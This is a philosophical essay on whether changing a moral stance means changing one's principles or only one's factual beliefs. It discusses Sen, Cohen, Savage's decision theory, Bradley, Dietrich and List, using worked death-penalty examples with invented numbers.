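Someone who learns that V is falling in this way has a reason to drop the rule about the money supply. She can fall back on the judgement that the government should not do anything that leads to inflation. If this also rests on a factual belief, she may have to move back again. Sen left the later steps open, but they might go as follows:

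| Value judgement | Factual belief behind it | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The money supply should not grow faster than output | Faster growth causes inflation | What if people held on to the extra money and prices stayed level? |
| The government should not cause inflation | Inflation makes savings worth less | What if savings, wages and pensions rose automatically with prices? |
| The government should not destroy people's savings | Old people need savings to live on | What if the state guaranteed everyone a comfortable old age? |
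| The government should not leave old people destitute | None that she can think of | None that she can think of |

She may be unable to imagine any circumstances in which she would give up the judgement in the last row. Sen hoped this procedure would lead people back to their basic judgements, but he did not think it could prove that they had reached one. He wrote, "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic."

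If a person sincerely says that her judgement would not hold in some conceivable case, that shows the judgement is non-basic. To show that it is basic, she would have to consider every conceivable set of circumstances, and nobody has done that. She may sincerely say that nothing would change her mind, but she is guessing about cases she has never considered. The same problem arises with "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

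This limits what people can claim for their principles. The woman can say that she kept her principle when she changed her mind about deterrence, and she may well be right, because her claim is about one change of belief. If she says that no fact could ever change her principle, she can't prove it, and asking her about brain tumors may be enough to refute her.

Her critics cannot show that a principle was non-basic just by pointing to someone who abandoned it, because Sen's definition concerns only changes in factual belief. The person may have dropped a basic judgement because a friend pointed out that it contradicted another of their values. Acting against a judgement does not show that someone has revised it either. Sen called a judgement "compulsive" if it settles what to do regardless of opposing reasons, and he thought that many judgements are not compulsive. For example, someone can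 think one coat is nicer but buy another because it costs less.

### Robbins and the morality of interest

Sen developed these ideas partly in reply to Lionel Robbins, whose 1932 essay on the nature of economics persuaded many economists to keep ethics out of their subject. Robbins held that science can often help people who disagree about means, but that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if it matters less. He wrote that "there is no room for argument" between two people who disagree about the morality of charging interest on loans, if they understand what they are talking about.

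The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that it is for sociologists to explain why people respond favorably to some facts and unfavorably to others. Mongin writes in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* that many economists still assume people can discuss facts and mathematics rationally, but not values.

Sen agreed that if a judgement really is basic to the person who makes it, nobody can dispute it by factual means. But he asked how Robbins could know that both people's judgements about interest were basic. One of them might condemn interest because she thinks that lenders ruin desperate borrowers, but accept it in a country where bankruptcy law protects borrowers. Evidence about bankruptcy would then be a good reason for her to reconsider. Since nobody can show that a judgement is basic, nobody can justifiably say that the argument is over.

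Sen also pointed out that someone whose value judgements were all basic could answer, without knowing any facts, every moral question they could answer at all. Such people are at best rare. Sen applied his test to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. According to Putnam, Sen showed that the better-known versions are best understood as non-basic if their supporters treat them as compulsive.

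Sen's reply doesn't prove that every dispute about ends has a factual solution. The woman and the man who thinks murderers deserve to die might go through a hundred hypothetical cases and disagree in all of them. They would have good reason to suspect they had reached basic judgements, but they could not rule out that the next case would help. Even if it didn't, either of them could try to show that the other's principles were inconsistent, a kind of argument Robbins left out.

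### Cohen's argument that the chain must end

Sen's procedure leads from one judgement to another that depends on fewer facts. Cohen tried to prove in "Facts and Principles" (2003), which he expanded in a 2008 book, that any such series must end in a principle that depends on no facts. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* notes that he thought he was contradicting the dominant view in political philosophy. His main opponent was John Rawls, who had written in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that only "the conditions of our life as we know it" can justify a conception of justice.

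By a principle, Cohen meant a general directive telling people what they ought or ought not to do. A fact is any other kind of truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The political philosopher Chris Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the argument's three premises, which are roughly as follows:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
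2. That explanation includes or implies a more ultimate principle, and a commitment to this further principle would survive denial of the fact.
3. The series of further principles comes to an end.

The first two premises imply that if the last principle in the series rested on a fact, another principle would have to come after it. So the last principle rests on no fact. Cohen called principles that rest on facts "fact-sensitive" and those that don't "fact-insensitive".

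Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, discuss one of Cohen's examples. A woman thinks that people should keep their promises, because only then can others safely pursue their projects. Asked why that fact supports promise-keeping, she answers that we ought to help people pursue their projects. She could still believe this if she discovered that people manage their projects well even when others break promises. If she is then asked why we ought to help, she may cite another fact, that people can be happy only if they can pursue their own projects. That fact supports helping them only because she also thinks that we should promote people's happiness.

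| Principle | Fact that supports it |
|---|---|
| Keep promises | People can safely pursue their projects only when others keep promises |
| Help people pursue their projects | People can be happy only if they can pursue their projects |
| Promote people's happiness | Possibly none |

Cohen allowed that the series might continue past happiness. If the principle about happiness rests on some further fact, the woman needs a fourth principle, and so on. But he found it implausible that the series could go on forever, since few people think there are infinitely many principles to draw on. He also restricted his claim to people who have a clear grasp of what their principles are and why they hold them. Someone who could never finish explaining why she holds a principle would lack that grasp.

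Mandle (2009) explains in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* that Cohen considered it self-evident that something always explains why a ground supports what it supports. Cohen defended his second premise mainly by challenging anyone who rejected it to explain satisfactorily, without invoking a further principle, why a fact supports a principle. The argument relies most heavily on this premise, but a challenge is a weaker defense than a proof.

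The argument is most persuasive when someone has left a principle unstated. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people. Critics worried that talented people could use it to demand enormous salaries in return for working productively. Rawls answered that, given how a competitive and open economy works, "excessive inequalities will not be the rule." Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, recounts Cohen's reply that no fact about the economy can show that an inequality is excessive unless there is already something wrong with inequality. Cohen concluded that Rawls was relying on a principle in favor of equality that did not come from his economics.

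### A fact-insensitive principle can still be abandoned

Cohen's thesis is about how principles justify one another, whereas Sen's distinction is about what a person would revise. When their factual beliefs change, a person might revise a principle whose justification doesn't depend on any fact, or keep one whose justification does.

Suppose a man justifies keeping promises only on the ground that it helps other people with their projects, but is so used to keeping them that he would still defend the rule if he learned that it didn't help. His judgement is basic in Sen's sense, because no change in his factual beliefs would make him give it up. It is also fact-sensitive in Cohen's sense, because his only justification for it rests on a fact.

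Suppose a woman believes in promoting people's happiness and doesn't base this on any fact. She then learns what her neighbors did during a war and is so disgusted that she stops caring whether people are happy. The discovery caused her to abandon her principle, but it didn't remove the principle's justification, which never depended on a belief that people behave well. Taken literally, Sen's definition makes her judgement non-basic even though the principle was fact-insensitive.

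A principle that rests on no fact is not necessarily one that a person will always hold, or the one she is surest of. She may be far more certain that it would be wrong to harm a particular baby than she is of any general principle that explains why. The order in which principles justify one another can therefore differ from the order of how firmly she holds them.

According to Kofman, Cohen also thought that people can be committed to an ultimate principle without having identified it. They can know that hurting their acquaintances is wrong without knowing why, much as they can know that a switch turns on a light without knowing anything about electricity. This makes the thesis harder to apply to a real change of mind, because a person who can't state her ultimate principle can't reliably report that it has stayed the same.

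### Is the last principle an empty conditional?

Kofman thinks Cohen's result is often trivial. Suppose a fact F supports a principle P, and the further principle is "if F, then P". Anyone who accepts P because of F is committed to this conditional, and could still accept it after they stop believing F. But the conditional only restates that F supports P, without explaining why.

The judgement that George ought to visit his mother in the hospital implies that anyone identical to George and in the same situation ought to do so too. This principle is true whether or not George exists, but it doesn't explain why he should go. A principle about what close relatives can do for each other in times of need would explain it. But Kofman argues that this principle is informative because it refers to facts about such relationships, even if it treats them as hypothetical. He concludes that Cohen faces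 a dilemma. Once someone has stated the most general relevant principle and the facts that support it, a further "fact-insensitive" principle will either repeat those facts after an "if" or omit them and become a platitude.

Some readers have compared Cohen to the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds another premise stating that the conclusion follows. Then the tortoise asks for another, and the process never ends. Ypi (2012) makes a similar regress objection, drawing on Plato's "Third Man" argument. If all large things are large because of a single Form of largeness, and that Form is itself large, it seems that a further Form must explain what the large things and the first Form have in common, and so on.

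Cohen replied to the comparison with the tortoise in a passage of his 2003 article that Bertram quotes. The tortoise refuses to accept an inference until Achilles adds something to it, whereas Cohen accepts that the fact supports the principle and only asks why. He claims that a satisfactory answer will always include a further principle, and that the questions stop when there is no supporting fact left to ask about.

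This shows that he doesn't need an endless series of answers, but not that every answer is informative. Kofman himself accepts that "help people pursue their projects" explains something about promises, because it is more general. It also explains why people should not steal a carpenter's tools or block a student's way to an exam. Da Costa's doctoral thesis defends Cohen with a theory that explaining means bringing many different things under a few general patterns, and concludes that none of the criticisms succeeds on this view. That seems a good defense of the promise example, but it does much less to support a conditional that covers only one case.

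The difference matters for anyone who claims to have kept the same principles. The woman who changed her mind about the death penalty could say that her principle was always "support executions if they deter murder, and oppose them if they don't". This is consistent with both of her stances, but it only lists them. Anyone who reverses a position can construct such a conditional afterward, even if the change was arbitrary. Her concern for innocent lives is a better candidate for the principle she kept, because it explains why deterrence mattered to her and also applies to prison sentences and speed limits.

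In *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, Berker questions more generally whether principles explain anything of this sort. If a principle only identifies which acts are wrong in every possible world, it implies that a certain broken promise is wrong, but not why. If it instead identifies what makes acts wrong, namely that they break a promise, then the broken promise already explains the wrongness and the principle isn't needed to explain it. This argument doesn't refute Cohen directly, because it concerns the explanation of particular moral facts, while Cohen wanted to explain why facts support general principles. But it suggests how someone might answer Cohen's challenge, by arguing that the benefits of promise-keeping support it without a further principle.

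### Facts inside a principle, and the weight it carries

In *Cohen to the Rescue*, Pogge distinguishes two ways in which a principle can be sensitive to facts. A principle is internally fact-sensitive if its content refers to facts, and externally fact-sensitive if it applies only when some fact outside its content holds. This distinction avoids a confusion that Cohen's term "fact-insensitive" can cause, which is that such a principle requires the same action in all circumstances.

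The woman's principle about executions is internally fact-sensitive, because what it requires of the state depends on whether executions save lives. An ultimate principle could work the same way. "Treat beings who can plan their own lives as equals" applies only where such beings exist, but someone could accept it without believing that any do. Pogge thinks that Cohen would probably accept ultimate principles like this. If so, Pogge's distinction makes the thesis less dramatic without refuting it. Rawls could rewrite his principles to begin "if people live under conditions like ours", and they would no longer depend on whether those conditions hold.

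Kofman argues that "Keep your promises" is highly simplified. People need not keep promises that someone forced them to make, or trivial promises if keeping them would cause serious harm. A complete version would need a long list of exceptions, each implying that some other value matters more in those circumstances. In his view, nobody can work out these priorities without considering what people need and what different actions would achieve.

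Cohen could accept the need for exceptions. He believed that there are several ultimate principles, that people can't always satisfy them all, and that no general method exists for combining them. "Discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate," he wrote. On this view, each ultimate principle can be independent of every fact, even though choosing between them in a particular case requires a great deal of factual knowledge.

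People can therefore keep all their principles and still change how much weight they give each one, as scientists have done with Kuhn's criteria. The woman's principle about executions combines an objection to killing with a concern for the lives that executions might save. If she came to care more about the first and less about the second, she could turn against the death penalty without any new belief about deterrence. She could truthfully say she had kept both values, but it would be misleading to add that only her view of the facts had changed.

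### Could the last principle be a rule of method?

Rawls is a constructivist, which means that he thinks principles of justice are valid because a suitable procedure selects them. His procedure is the original position, an imaginary choice in which people agree on principles for their society without knowing what their own place in it will be. They do know general facts about psychology and economics, so the principles they choose depend on facts. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that constructivists can accept Cohen's reasoning and still deny that the final principle is a moral one. They describe a series of answers that a constructivist could give:

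- People should act on the principles that the procedure selects, because it is the best way to justify principles without assuming that moral facts exist independently of us.
- Nobody should rest principles on such moral facts, because there is no compelling proof that they exist or that they don't.
- Nobody building a theory should start from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know.

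The last of these is independent of every fact, as Cohen requires. But it is a rule about how to construct theories, not directly about how to treat other people.

Cohen had anticipated this reply and answered that "procedure is not ultimate". The procedure itself needs a justification, and Rawls designed his on the assumption that people are free and equal, which looks like a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini respond with a story about three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, one wants ginger-haired people to have a larger share of everything, and the third believes in equality. None of them can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that everybody obey a chosen dictator, the others have no reason to accept, because they have no evidence that the dictator has better access to the truth. So they must look for rules that all of them can regard as justified. They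 treat one another as equals because none of them has special authority, so they need not assume that equality is valuable in itself.

This probably does not produce a theory of justice without a moral premise. The person who wants a hierarchy might admit that he can't prove his view and impose it anyway. Ronzoni and Valentini would call this irrational, but the more obvious complaint is that people should not force on others what they can't justify to them, and that sounds like a moral principle. Defenders of Cohen add that he never accepted a sharp division between principles for acting and principles for choosing other principles. Ronzoni and Valentini say that they have only sketched how a rule of method could generate principles of justice. They also suspect that the dispute would be largely verbal if Cohen counted their final rule as a moral principle.

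Either way, the series ends with a standard that depends on no fact. If they are right, it is a standard for handling evidence, like the ones scientists use to choose between theories. Two people could then share it and still reach different moral principles. For example, one of them might believe that someone had proved that moral facts exist, and so no longer need the procedure.

### What explains a principle and what gives people reason to accept it

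Mandle objects that Cohen's idea of justification is too narrow. In reflective equilibrium, principles and particular judgements can support each other. A person might oppose slavery because she believes in equality, and also be confident in equality partly because it condemns slavery. Cohen admitted that it is "bewildering" to try to say what principles we would affirm for beings like human adults who lived for only twenty-four hours. Mandle takes this as a sign that people should begin with the cases they understand best, which involve human beings in familiar circumstances, rather than with principles meant to hold for every conceivable creature.

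He also asks how anyone could justify an ultimate principle. Facts can't justify it if Cohen's argument is right, and if another principle justified it, it would not be ultimate. Cohen tried to stay neutral on this, allowing that such principles might be self-evident or need no grounds.

In the discussion that followed Mandle's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka replied that Cohen was concerned with what makes a principle true, which is different from what gives people reason to believe it. The law of gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discover the law by watching things fall. In the same way, a moral principle could be true without anything deeper to explain it, even if people learned of it by noticing that it fits their judgements about particular cases. This answers much of Mandle's objection, although not everyone will agree that anything makes a moral principle true apart from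 the reasons for accepting it. Mandle said he could not see the difference. He also pointed to a footnote in which Cohen allowed people to move back and forth between principles and moral judgements but refused to add factual beliefs "to the mix".

Political realists, who think that political philosophers pay too little attention to how politics works, develop this criticism. They can allow that Cohen is right about the logical order of a person's principles, but they deny that this order shows which principles she has good reason to accept. Someone might be drawn to a socialist principle of equal sharing and then conclude that, given what people are like, a state could put it into practice only through constant repression. If she rejected the principle for that reason, a belief about human behavior would have affected which principles she accepts.

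Defenders of Cohen answer that she is relying on the structure he described. The prospect of repression counts against equal sharing only because she also believes that states should not repress people. They compare the realists to someone who uses a rule of logic to argue against that rule. Realists can accept that she holds this further principle and reply that she still needed the facts to decide what to think about equal sharing. Both sides could be right about her. Her objection to repression might not rest on any fact, and she might still have learned from facts about human behavior that a state could not satisfy both principles, so she had to decide which one to give up.

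## Why does new information leave values untouched in decision theory?

Someone who finds that two of her principles conflict in practice has to decide how much each one matters. Standard decision theory represents such decisions with two separate sets of numbers, one for how likely she thinks things are and one for how much she wants them. She uses both sets to choose, but new information changes only the first set. With this theory we can calculate when the woman in the death penalty example should reverse her position, and say exactly what she keeps when she does.

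### Acts, states and consequences

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known version of the theory in 1954. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), explain it with a student who is deciding whether to apply to a university. There are three ingredients:

- Acts are the options. The student can apply or not apply.
- States are ways the world might be, whatever she does. The university might be willing to accept her, or it might not.
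- Consequences are what she ends up with, given an act and a state. For example, she might make the effort of applying and get a rejection.

The student has a credence in each state and a utility for each consequence, which is a number for how much she wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by her credences in the states that lead to them. Her credence that the university would accept her is 0.4. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20, applying and failing has a utility of −10, and not applying has a utility of 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than the 0 for not applying, so she should apply.

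The woman can decide about the death penalty in the same way. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that her state will execute ten people if it keeps the penalty. She counts each execution as −1 and each murder prevented as +1. If deterrence is real, each execution prevents three murders, and otherwise it prevents none. Abolition is the baseline, at 0.

| | Executions deter murder | Executions do not deter murder |
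|---|---|---|
| Retain the penalty | Ten executions, thirty murders prevented: +20 | Ten executions, no murders prevented: −10 |
| Abolish it | 0 | 0 |

If p is her credence that executions deter murder, the expected utility of retaining the penalty is 20p − 10(1 − p), or 10(3p − 1). This is positive whenever p is above one third, so she can support executions even if she thinks they probably don't deter murder. At p = 0.6, retaining the penalty has an expected utility of 8, and she supports it.

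### What a study changes

Suppose she now reads a study whose authors found no deterrent effect. She thinks that such a study has an 80% chance of finding no effect if there is none, and a 20% chance of finding none if there is one. The result is therefore four times likelier if executions don't deter murder. Conditionalization then gives her new credence:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(E | H) × P_old(H) / P_old(E)

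Here H is that executions deter murder and E is that the study found no effect. Before reading the study, she had a credence of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 that H and E were both true, and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 that E was true and H was false. Her new credence in H is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27. Retaining the penalty is now worth about −1.8, so she opposes it.

Her stance has reversed, but every number in the table is unchanged. An execution still counts −1 and a prevented murder +1, because conditionalization is a rule for updating credences and doesn't involve utilities.

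New information can leave utilities unchanged because, in Savage's theory, a consequence has to include everything the person cares about, so its utility doesn't depend on which state or act produced it. "Ten executions, thirty murders prevented" is meant to be complete in this way. Finding out whether executions deter murder tells the woman which consequence she will get, and she has already decided how good each one is. If she also cared about whether the state or a private citizen does the killing, she would have to include that in the consequences too.

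The result depends on the strength of the evidence. If the finding had been only three times as likely without deterrence as with it, her credence would have fallen to exactly one third and she would have been indifferent. If the finding had been uninformative, as the National Research Council committee judged such research to be, it would have been equally likely either way and her credence would have stayed at 0.6.

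The result also depends on her initial credence. Someone with the same utilities who started at 0.9 would fall only to about 0.69 after reading the same study, and retaining the penalty would still be worth about +10.8 to her. So two people can share all their values, read the same study and update by the same rule, yet still disagree about whether to retain the penalty.

The man who thinks murderers deserve to die would fill in the table differently. If each execution counts +1 for him, retaining the penalty is worth 10(3p + 1). This is +10 even when he is certain that executions deter nobody, so no value of p could reverse his stance, but a run of exonerations could. Suppose executing an innocent person counts −19 for him, and q is his credence that a given prisoner is innocent. Leaving deterrence aside, an execution is then worth (1 − q) − 19q = 1 − 20q. He should turn against the death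 penalty once he thinks more than one in twenty executed people are innocent.

### Preferences that rest on other preferences

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it doesn't rest on any other preference the person has, and derived if it rests on other preferences together with beliefs. If someone offers you a choice of two lottery tickets, you will probably be indifferent. If you then learn that the ticket on the left has won, you will want that one, because you wanted a winning ticket all along. In Savage's theory, preferences among consequences are fundamental and preferences among acts are derived. The woman's support for executions and her later opposition to them are both derived preferences.

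Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* describes someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old and no longer wants it. This person always preferred fresh sushi to none, and no sushi to bad sushi. The paper also describes someone who wants to go for a walk until it starts to rain. The person's ranking of fully described situations does not change in either case.

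Two people can want the same things but differ in which preferences are fundamental. In another of Strohmaier and Messerli's examples, one person wants to obey God because she wants to do good and believes that God commands it. Another wants to do good because he wants to obey God and believes the same. They may behave identically for years, but if both stop believing that God commands the good, she loses her reason to obey and he loses his reason to do good.

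Strohmaier and Messerli argue that people have fundamental preferences, because the only alternatives are an endless chain of preferences or a circle. A finite brain can't store an endless chain. A circle would be odd, like justifying a career in philosophy by a preference for thought over money, and then justifying that preference by a preference for a career in philosophy. Their argument resembles Cohen's argument that a series of principles must end somewhere.

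The philosopher Richard Bradley criticizes the idea of a preference that nothing a person learned could change, which is close to what Sen meant by a basic value judgement. He points out that people want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy, but not if this would make others envious enough to kill them. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a fundamental preference in their sense doesn't have to be permanent. They imagine an outgoing person who loses all interest in parties after learning from a letter that someone she loves has died. This information changed a fundamental preference, but not by showing her that parties were a poor means to something else she wanted.

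Information can therefore change a person's values, but in the standard theory it can't do so through conditionalization, the only effect of information that the theory covers.

### A second thing that stays fixed

To arrive at 0.27, the woman needed both the study and a view about how often such studies go wrong. Someone who thought such studies worthless would have stayed at 0.6 after reading the same pages.

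The American philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), calls a person's rule for getting from evidence to credences her confirmational commitment. The rule is a function that takes any set of things she might fully believe and gives the credences she should have if she believed them. Elsewhere, Levi says that a person's state of belief has two components, what she fully believes and her confirmational commitment. Either can change without the other.

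The woman's commitment might include two entries, "0.6 if I have seen no study" and "0.27 if I have seen a study that found no effect". When she reads the study, she moves from the first entry to the second, but the entries don't change. Levi points out that updating by conditionalization assumes this, since her new credence will equal her old credence given the evidence only if her commitment stays the same. So "follow the evidence" can stay constant when she changes her mind, as her utilities do. If she began relying on police officers' impressions instead of statistical studies, she would keep her utilities but change her commitment.

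Some philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap, hoped that logic alone would single out one correct commitment. If it did, "follow the evidence" would mean the same thing for everyone. Levi thought this hope had failed and that rational people can choose among many commitments. Two people can then both follow the evidence, each by keeping to a coherent rule, and still disagree about what a study shows.

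Levi also thought that people sometimes have good reason to change their commitment, but that it is hard to do so fairly. If the woman begins to doubt whether such studies mean anything, she can't settle the matter with credences that already assume they do. He says she should retreat to a neutral position in which she treats more than one probability as permissible. In the example, her credence in deterrence would range from 0.27 to 0.6, and the value of retaining the penalty from −1.8 to +8. She could not use expected utility to choose a side until she had decided how to read the studies. It would be misleading for her to say meanwhile that she was only waiting for more facts, because she would also be choosing a standard.

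### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Savage's theory doesn't rule out a change in utilities, but it includes no rule for one. Many economists have gone further and assumed that fundamental preferences don't change at all. The best-known defense of this assumption is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), whose title means "there is no disputing about tastes". They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, economists should explain changes in behavior by changes in prices or incomes, both interpreted very broadly.

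Stigler and Becker say that someone who likes classical music more the more she hears still has the same utility function, even though her taste seems to have changed. In their account, she wants music appreciation, which she produces from her own time and skill. In a made-up example, an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. With experience, each unit takes her half an hour instead of an hour, so she consumes more of it, just as she might buy more coffee if the price fell by half.

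They treat heroin as a way of producing euphoria. Each use makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user who won't accept much less of it will take more and more of the drug. In their account, advertising leads buyers to believe, correctly or not, that a product will give them more of something they already want, such as prestige. This is the closest of their examples to the woman's case, because she also changed her mind about what a means would achieve.

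Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis that tastes are fixed "does not permit of direct proof" and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. In their view, an economist who explains behavior by a change in tastes has stopped investigating just when the question became interesting. That seems like good advice for anyone trying to understand a reversal. Before concluding that the woman has become a different sort of person, her friends should ask what she has been reading. But following this advice doesn't show that every reversal has a factual explanation.

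Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental preferences sometimes do change. Preferences depend on the brain, and heroin alters the brain, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. The same argument applies to growing up and to pregnancy. They also argue that explanations that hold tastes fixed are less simple than they look. To explain addiction, Stigler and Becker had to introduce euphoria, a stock of "euphoric capital" that heroin depletes, and a demand that hardly responds to price. Bradley similarly argues that the changes in belief an economist has to suppose to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

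The claim that tastes hardly differ between people is also much stronger than the woman needs. It would mean that she and the man ultimately want the same things. It is simpler to suppose that he thinks murderers deserve to die and she doesn't, though an economist could look for a shared desire behind both positions, perhaps for social order.

### How much detail goes into a consequence

Lang and van der Torre point out that in every case like the sushi one, whether a preference has changed depends partly on how finely the theorist divides up the options. The diner's ranking changed if the options are just "eat" and "don't eat", but not if they are "eat fresh sushi", "eat old sushi" and "eat nothing".

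They discuss a harder case, in which Alice is looking for an apartment and cares more about price than quality. She then wins ten million dollars in a lottery and cares more about quality. One could say that her tastes have changed, or that she always preferred cheap apartments if poor and good ones if rich, and only her bank balance has changed.

A theorist who adds enough detail can explain almost any change of mind while keeping the person's preferences fixed. The economist Franz Dietrich and the political philosopher Christian List, whom Strohmaier and Messerli quote, object that the theorist must then attribute to the person beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely described possibilities, most of which the person has never thought about. The simple account of tastes therefore requires a very complicated account of the mind.

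So values stay fixed in decision theory mainly because theorists assume they do when choosing what counts as a consequence. The assumption is natural in the woman's case, because the table contains only things she would mention herself, and the study bears directly on one of them. It is much less natural when theorists can keep her values constant only by adding a clause that nobody would have thought of before she changed her mind.

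### Bradley's three models

One can ask what must stay fixed for a particular change in preferences to make sense, rather than whether preferences are fixed. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley sets out three models that differ in how much they allow to vary.

In the classical conditioning model, only a person's information changes. Her prior beliefs and fundamental desires stay the same, as in the original calculation. In the Jeffrey conditioning model, her prior beliefs can change too. The name comes from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave a rule for cases where experience shifts a person's credence in E without making her certain of it:

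P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not E) × P_new(not E)

Suppose the woman never read the study but half remembers a headline about it, which leaves her 80% sure that the study found no effect. Her old credence in deterrence was 0.27 given that finding and about 0.86 given the opposite finding. Her new credence is therefore 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.2, or about 0.39. Retaining the penalty is still worth about +1.7, so she should keep supporting it. She would have to be about 90% sure that the study found no effect before she had reason to change her position.

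In Bradley's generalized conditioning model, fundamental desires can also change. Suppose the woman learns nothing and her credence stays at 0.6, but she now values each execution at −2 instead of −1. Retaining the penalty is then worth 10(3 × 0.6 − 2) = −2.

| Model | What can change | Invented example | Value of retaining the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | She reads the study | From +8 to −1.8 |
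| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | She half remembers a headline | From +8 to +1.7 |
| Generalized conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | Executions trouble her twice as much | From +8 to −2 |

The woman who read the study and the woman who is now more troubled by executions have shifted their positions by almost the same amount, and they will vote the same way. Only the woman who read the study has kept the same values. It is difficult to tell from people's choices which of these changes they have gone through.

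A change in values can be orderly too. Changing one preference often forces a person to change others to stay consistent, much as giving up one belief does. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, adapt the AGM theory of belief revision to preferences. Suppose someone ranks life without parole above execution, and execution above twenty years in prison. She then becomes convinced that twenty years is better than life without parole. If she simply added this to her old ranking, her preferences would form a circle. She can avoid this by keeping her preference for life without parole over execution, which puts execution last, by keeping her preference for execution over twenty years, which puts execution first, or by dropping both. Haret and Wallner show that if her revisions are coherent in certain ways, she is acting as if she had ranked her preferences by how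 much she wants to keep them. This is like Gärdenfors's ranking of beliefs by entrenchment, but it need not include any beliefs about facts.

Researchers haven't settled which kind of model best describes such changes. In *Preference change and conservatism* (2013), Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's approach with Sven Ove Hansson's AGM-style model. He criticizes Bradley's approach as unrealistic and says it omits an important way that preferences change.

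### When different reasons start to matter

Bradley's third model allows fundamental desires to change, which raises the question of where such a change comes from. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, start from cases that seem to involve more than learning. In one, a businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. In another, a racist befriends a new neighbor of another race and gives up his racism. Dietrich and List find it unsatisfying to say that these people merely learned new facts.

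According to one theory, people form their preferences by looking at only some features of their options, called the motivationally salient features. Preferences change when a feature becomes salient or stops being so, even if the person knew about it all along. One argument for distinguishing this from learning is that features can lose salience as well as gain it. A poor person who becomes rich may stop caring about how policies affect the poor without forgetting anything she knew about poverty.

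Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give the example of a person comparing cakes that may be sweet or not, and healthy or not. She ranks having both features first, then health alone, then sweetness alone, then neither. They call this ranking of combinations of features her weighing relation. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. If health becomes salient too, she prefers the healthy one. She has learned nothing about the cakes, and her weighing relation hasn't changed.

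In the 2011 version, the utility of an option is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions, so the woman could also reverse her stance if another dimension became salient. Suppose again that p is 0.6, so that the murders she expects executions to prevent are worth +18 and the ten executions −10, and that the risk of executing innocent people would be worth −15 if she took it into account. She has always known that courts make mistakes, but this has never played a part in her view, so the penalty is worth +8 to her. Then she meets a man who spent twenty years on death row for a murder he didn't commit, and she can no longer think about executions without thinking of him. The risk is now salient, which brings the total to −7.

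She has kept her principles if they are the weights she gives to each consideration once it moves her. If they are the considerations that actually move her, she has gained a principle. But she can't say that only her view of the facts changed, because she already believed that courts make mistakes and her credence in deterrence hasn't changed.

One worry is that this account could fit any behavior, because a theorist could always say that the person's weighing relation stayed constant and something new became salient. The account would then be about as informative as the principle "support executions if they deter murder, and oppose them if they don't". Dietrich and List impose some limits, though. For example, when a feature becomes salient, the person's preference between two options that lack it must stay the same. If she starts to care about sweetness, that shouldn't change how she ranks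 two cakes that aren't sweet.

That is a real test on only one of the two readings Dietrich and List allow. It may be a claim about psychology, which experiments could refute if researchers could measure salience independently. But their conditions can also be read as purely formal, in which case a violation means only that the theorist has picked out the wrong features. The constant weights would then be the same kind of assumption as Stigler and Becker's constant tastes.

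### What if values were beliefs?

All these theories use separate numbers for beliefs and desires. Some philosophers think this is a mistake because, at least for a rational person, wanting something is believing that it is good. If they are right, a principle is a kind of belief and might change in response to evidence like any other. The woman's distinction between her principles and her view of the facts would then seem much harder to defend.

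The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Desire as belief*, an article that he first published in 1988, used decision theory to argue against one version of this view. He defended Hume's position that desires move people to act and beliefs only guide them. Let A be the statement that the state abolishes the death penalty, and A° the statement that abolition would be good. On the view that Lewis attacked, how much a rational person wants A equals her credence that A would be good:

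V(A) = P(A°)

Lewis also required that learning that A is true should not change how much a person wants A. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, call this invariance. It follows naturally from Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where the value of A is the average value of all the ways A might come true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Learning A doesn't alter those weights, so the average stays the same as long as each fully described possibility keeps its value.

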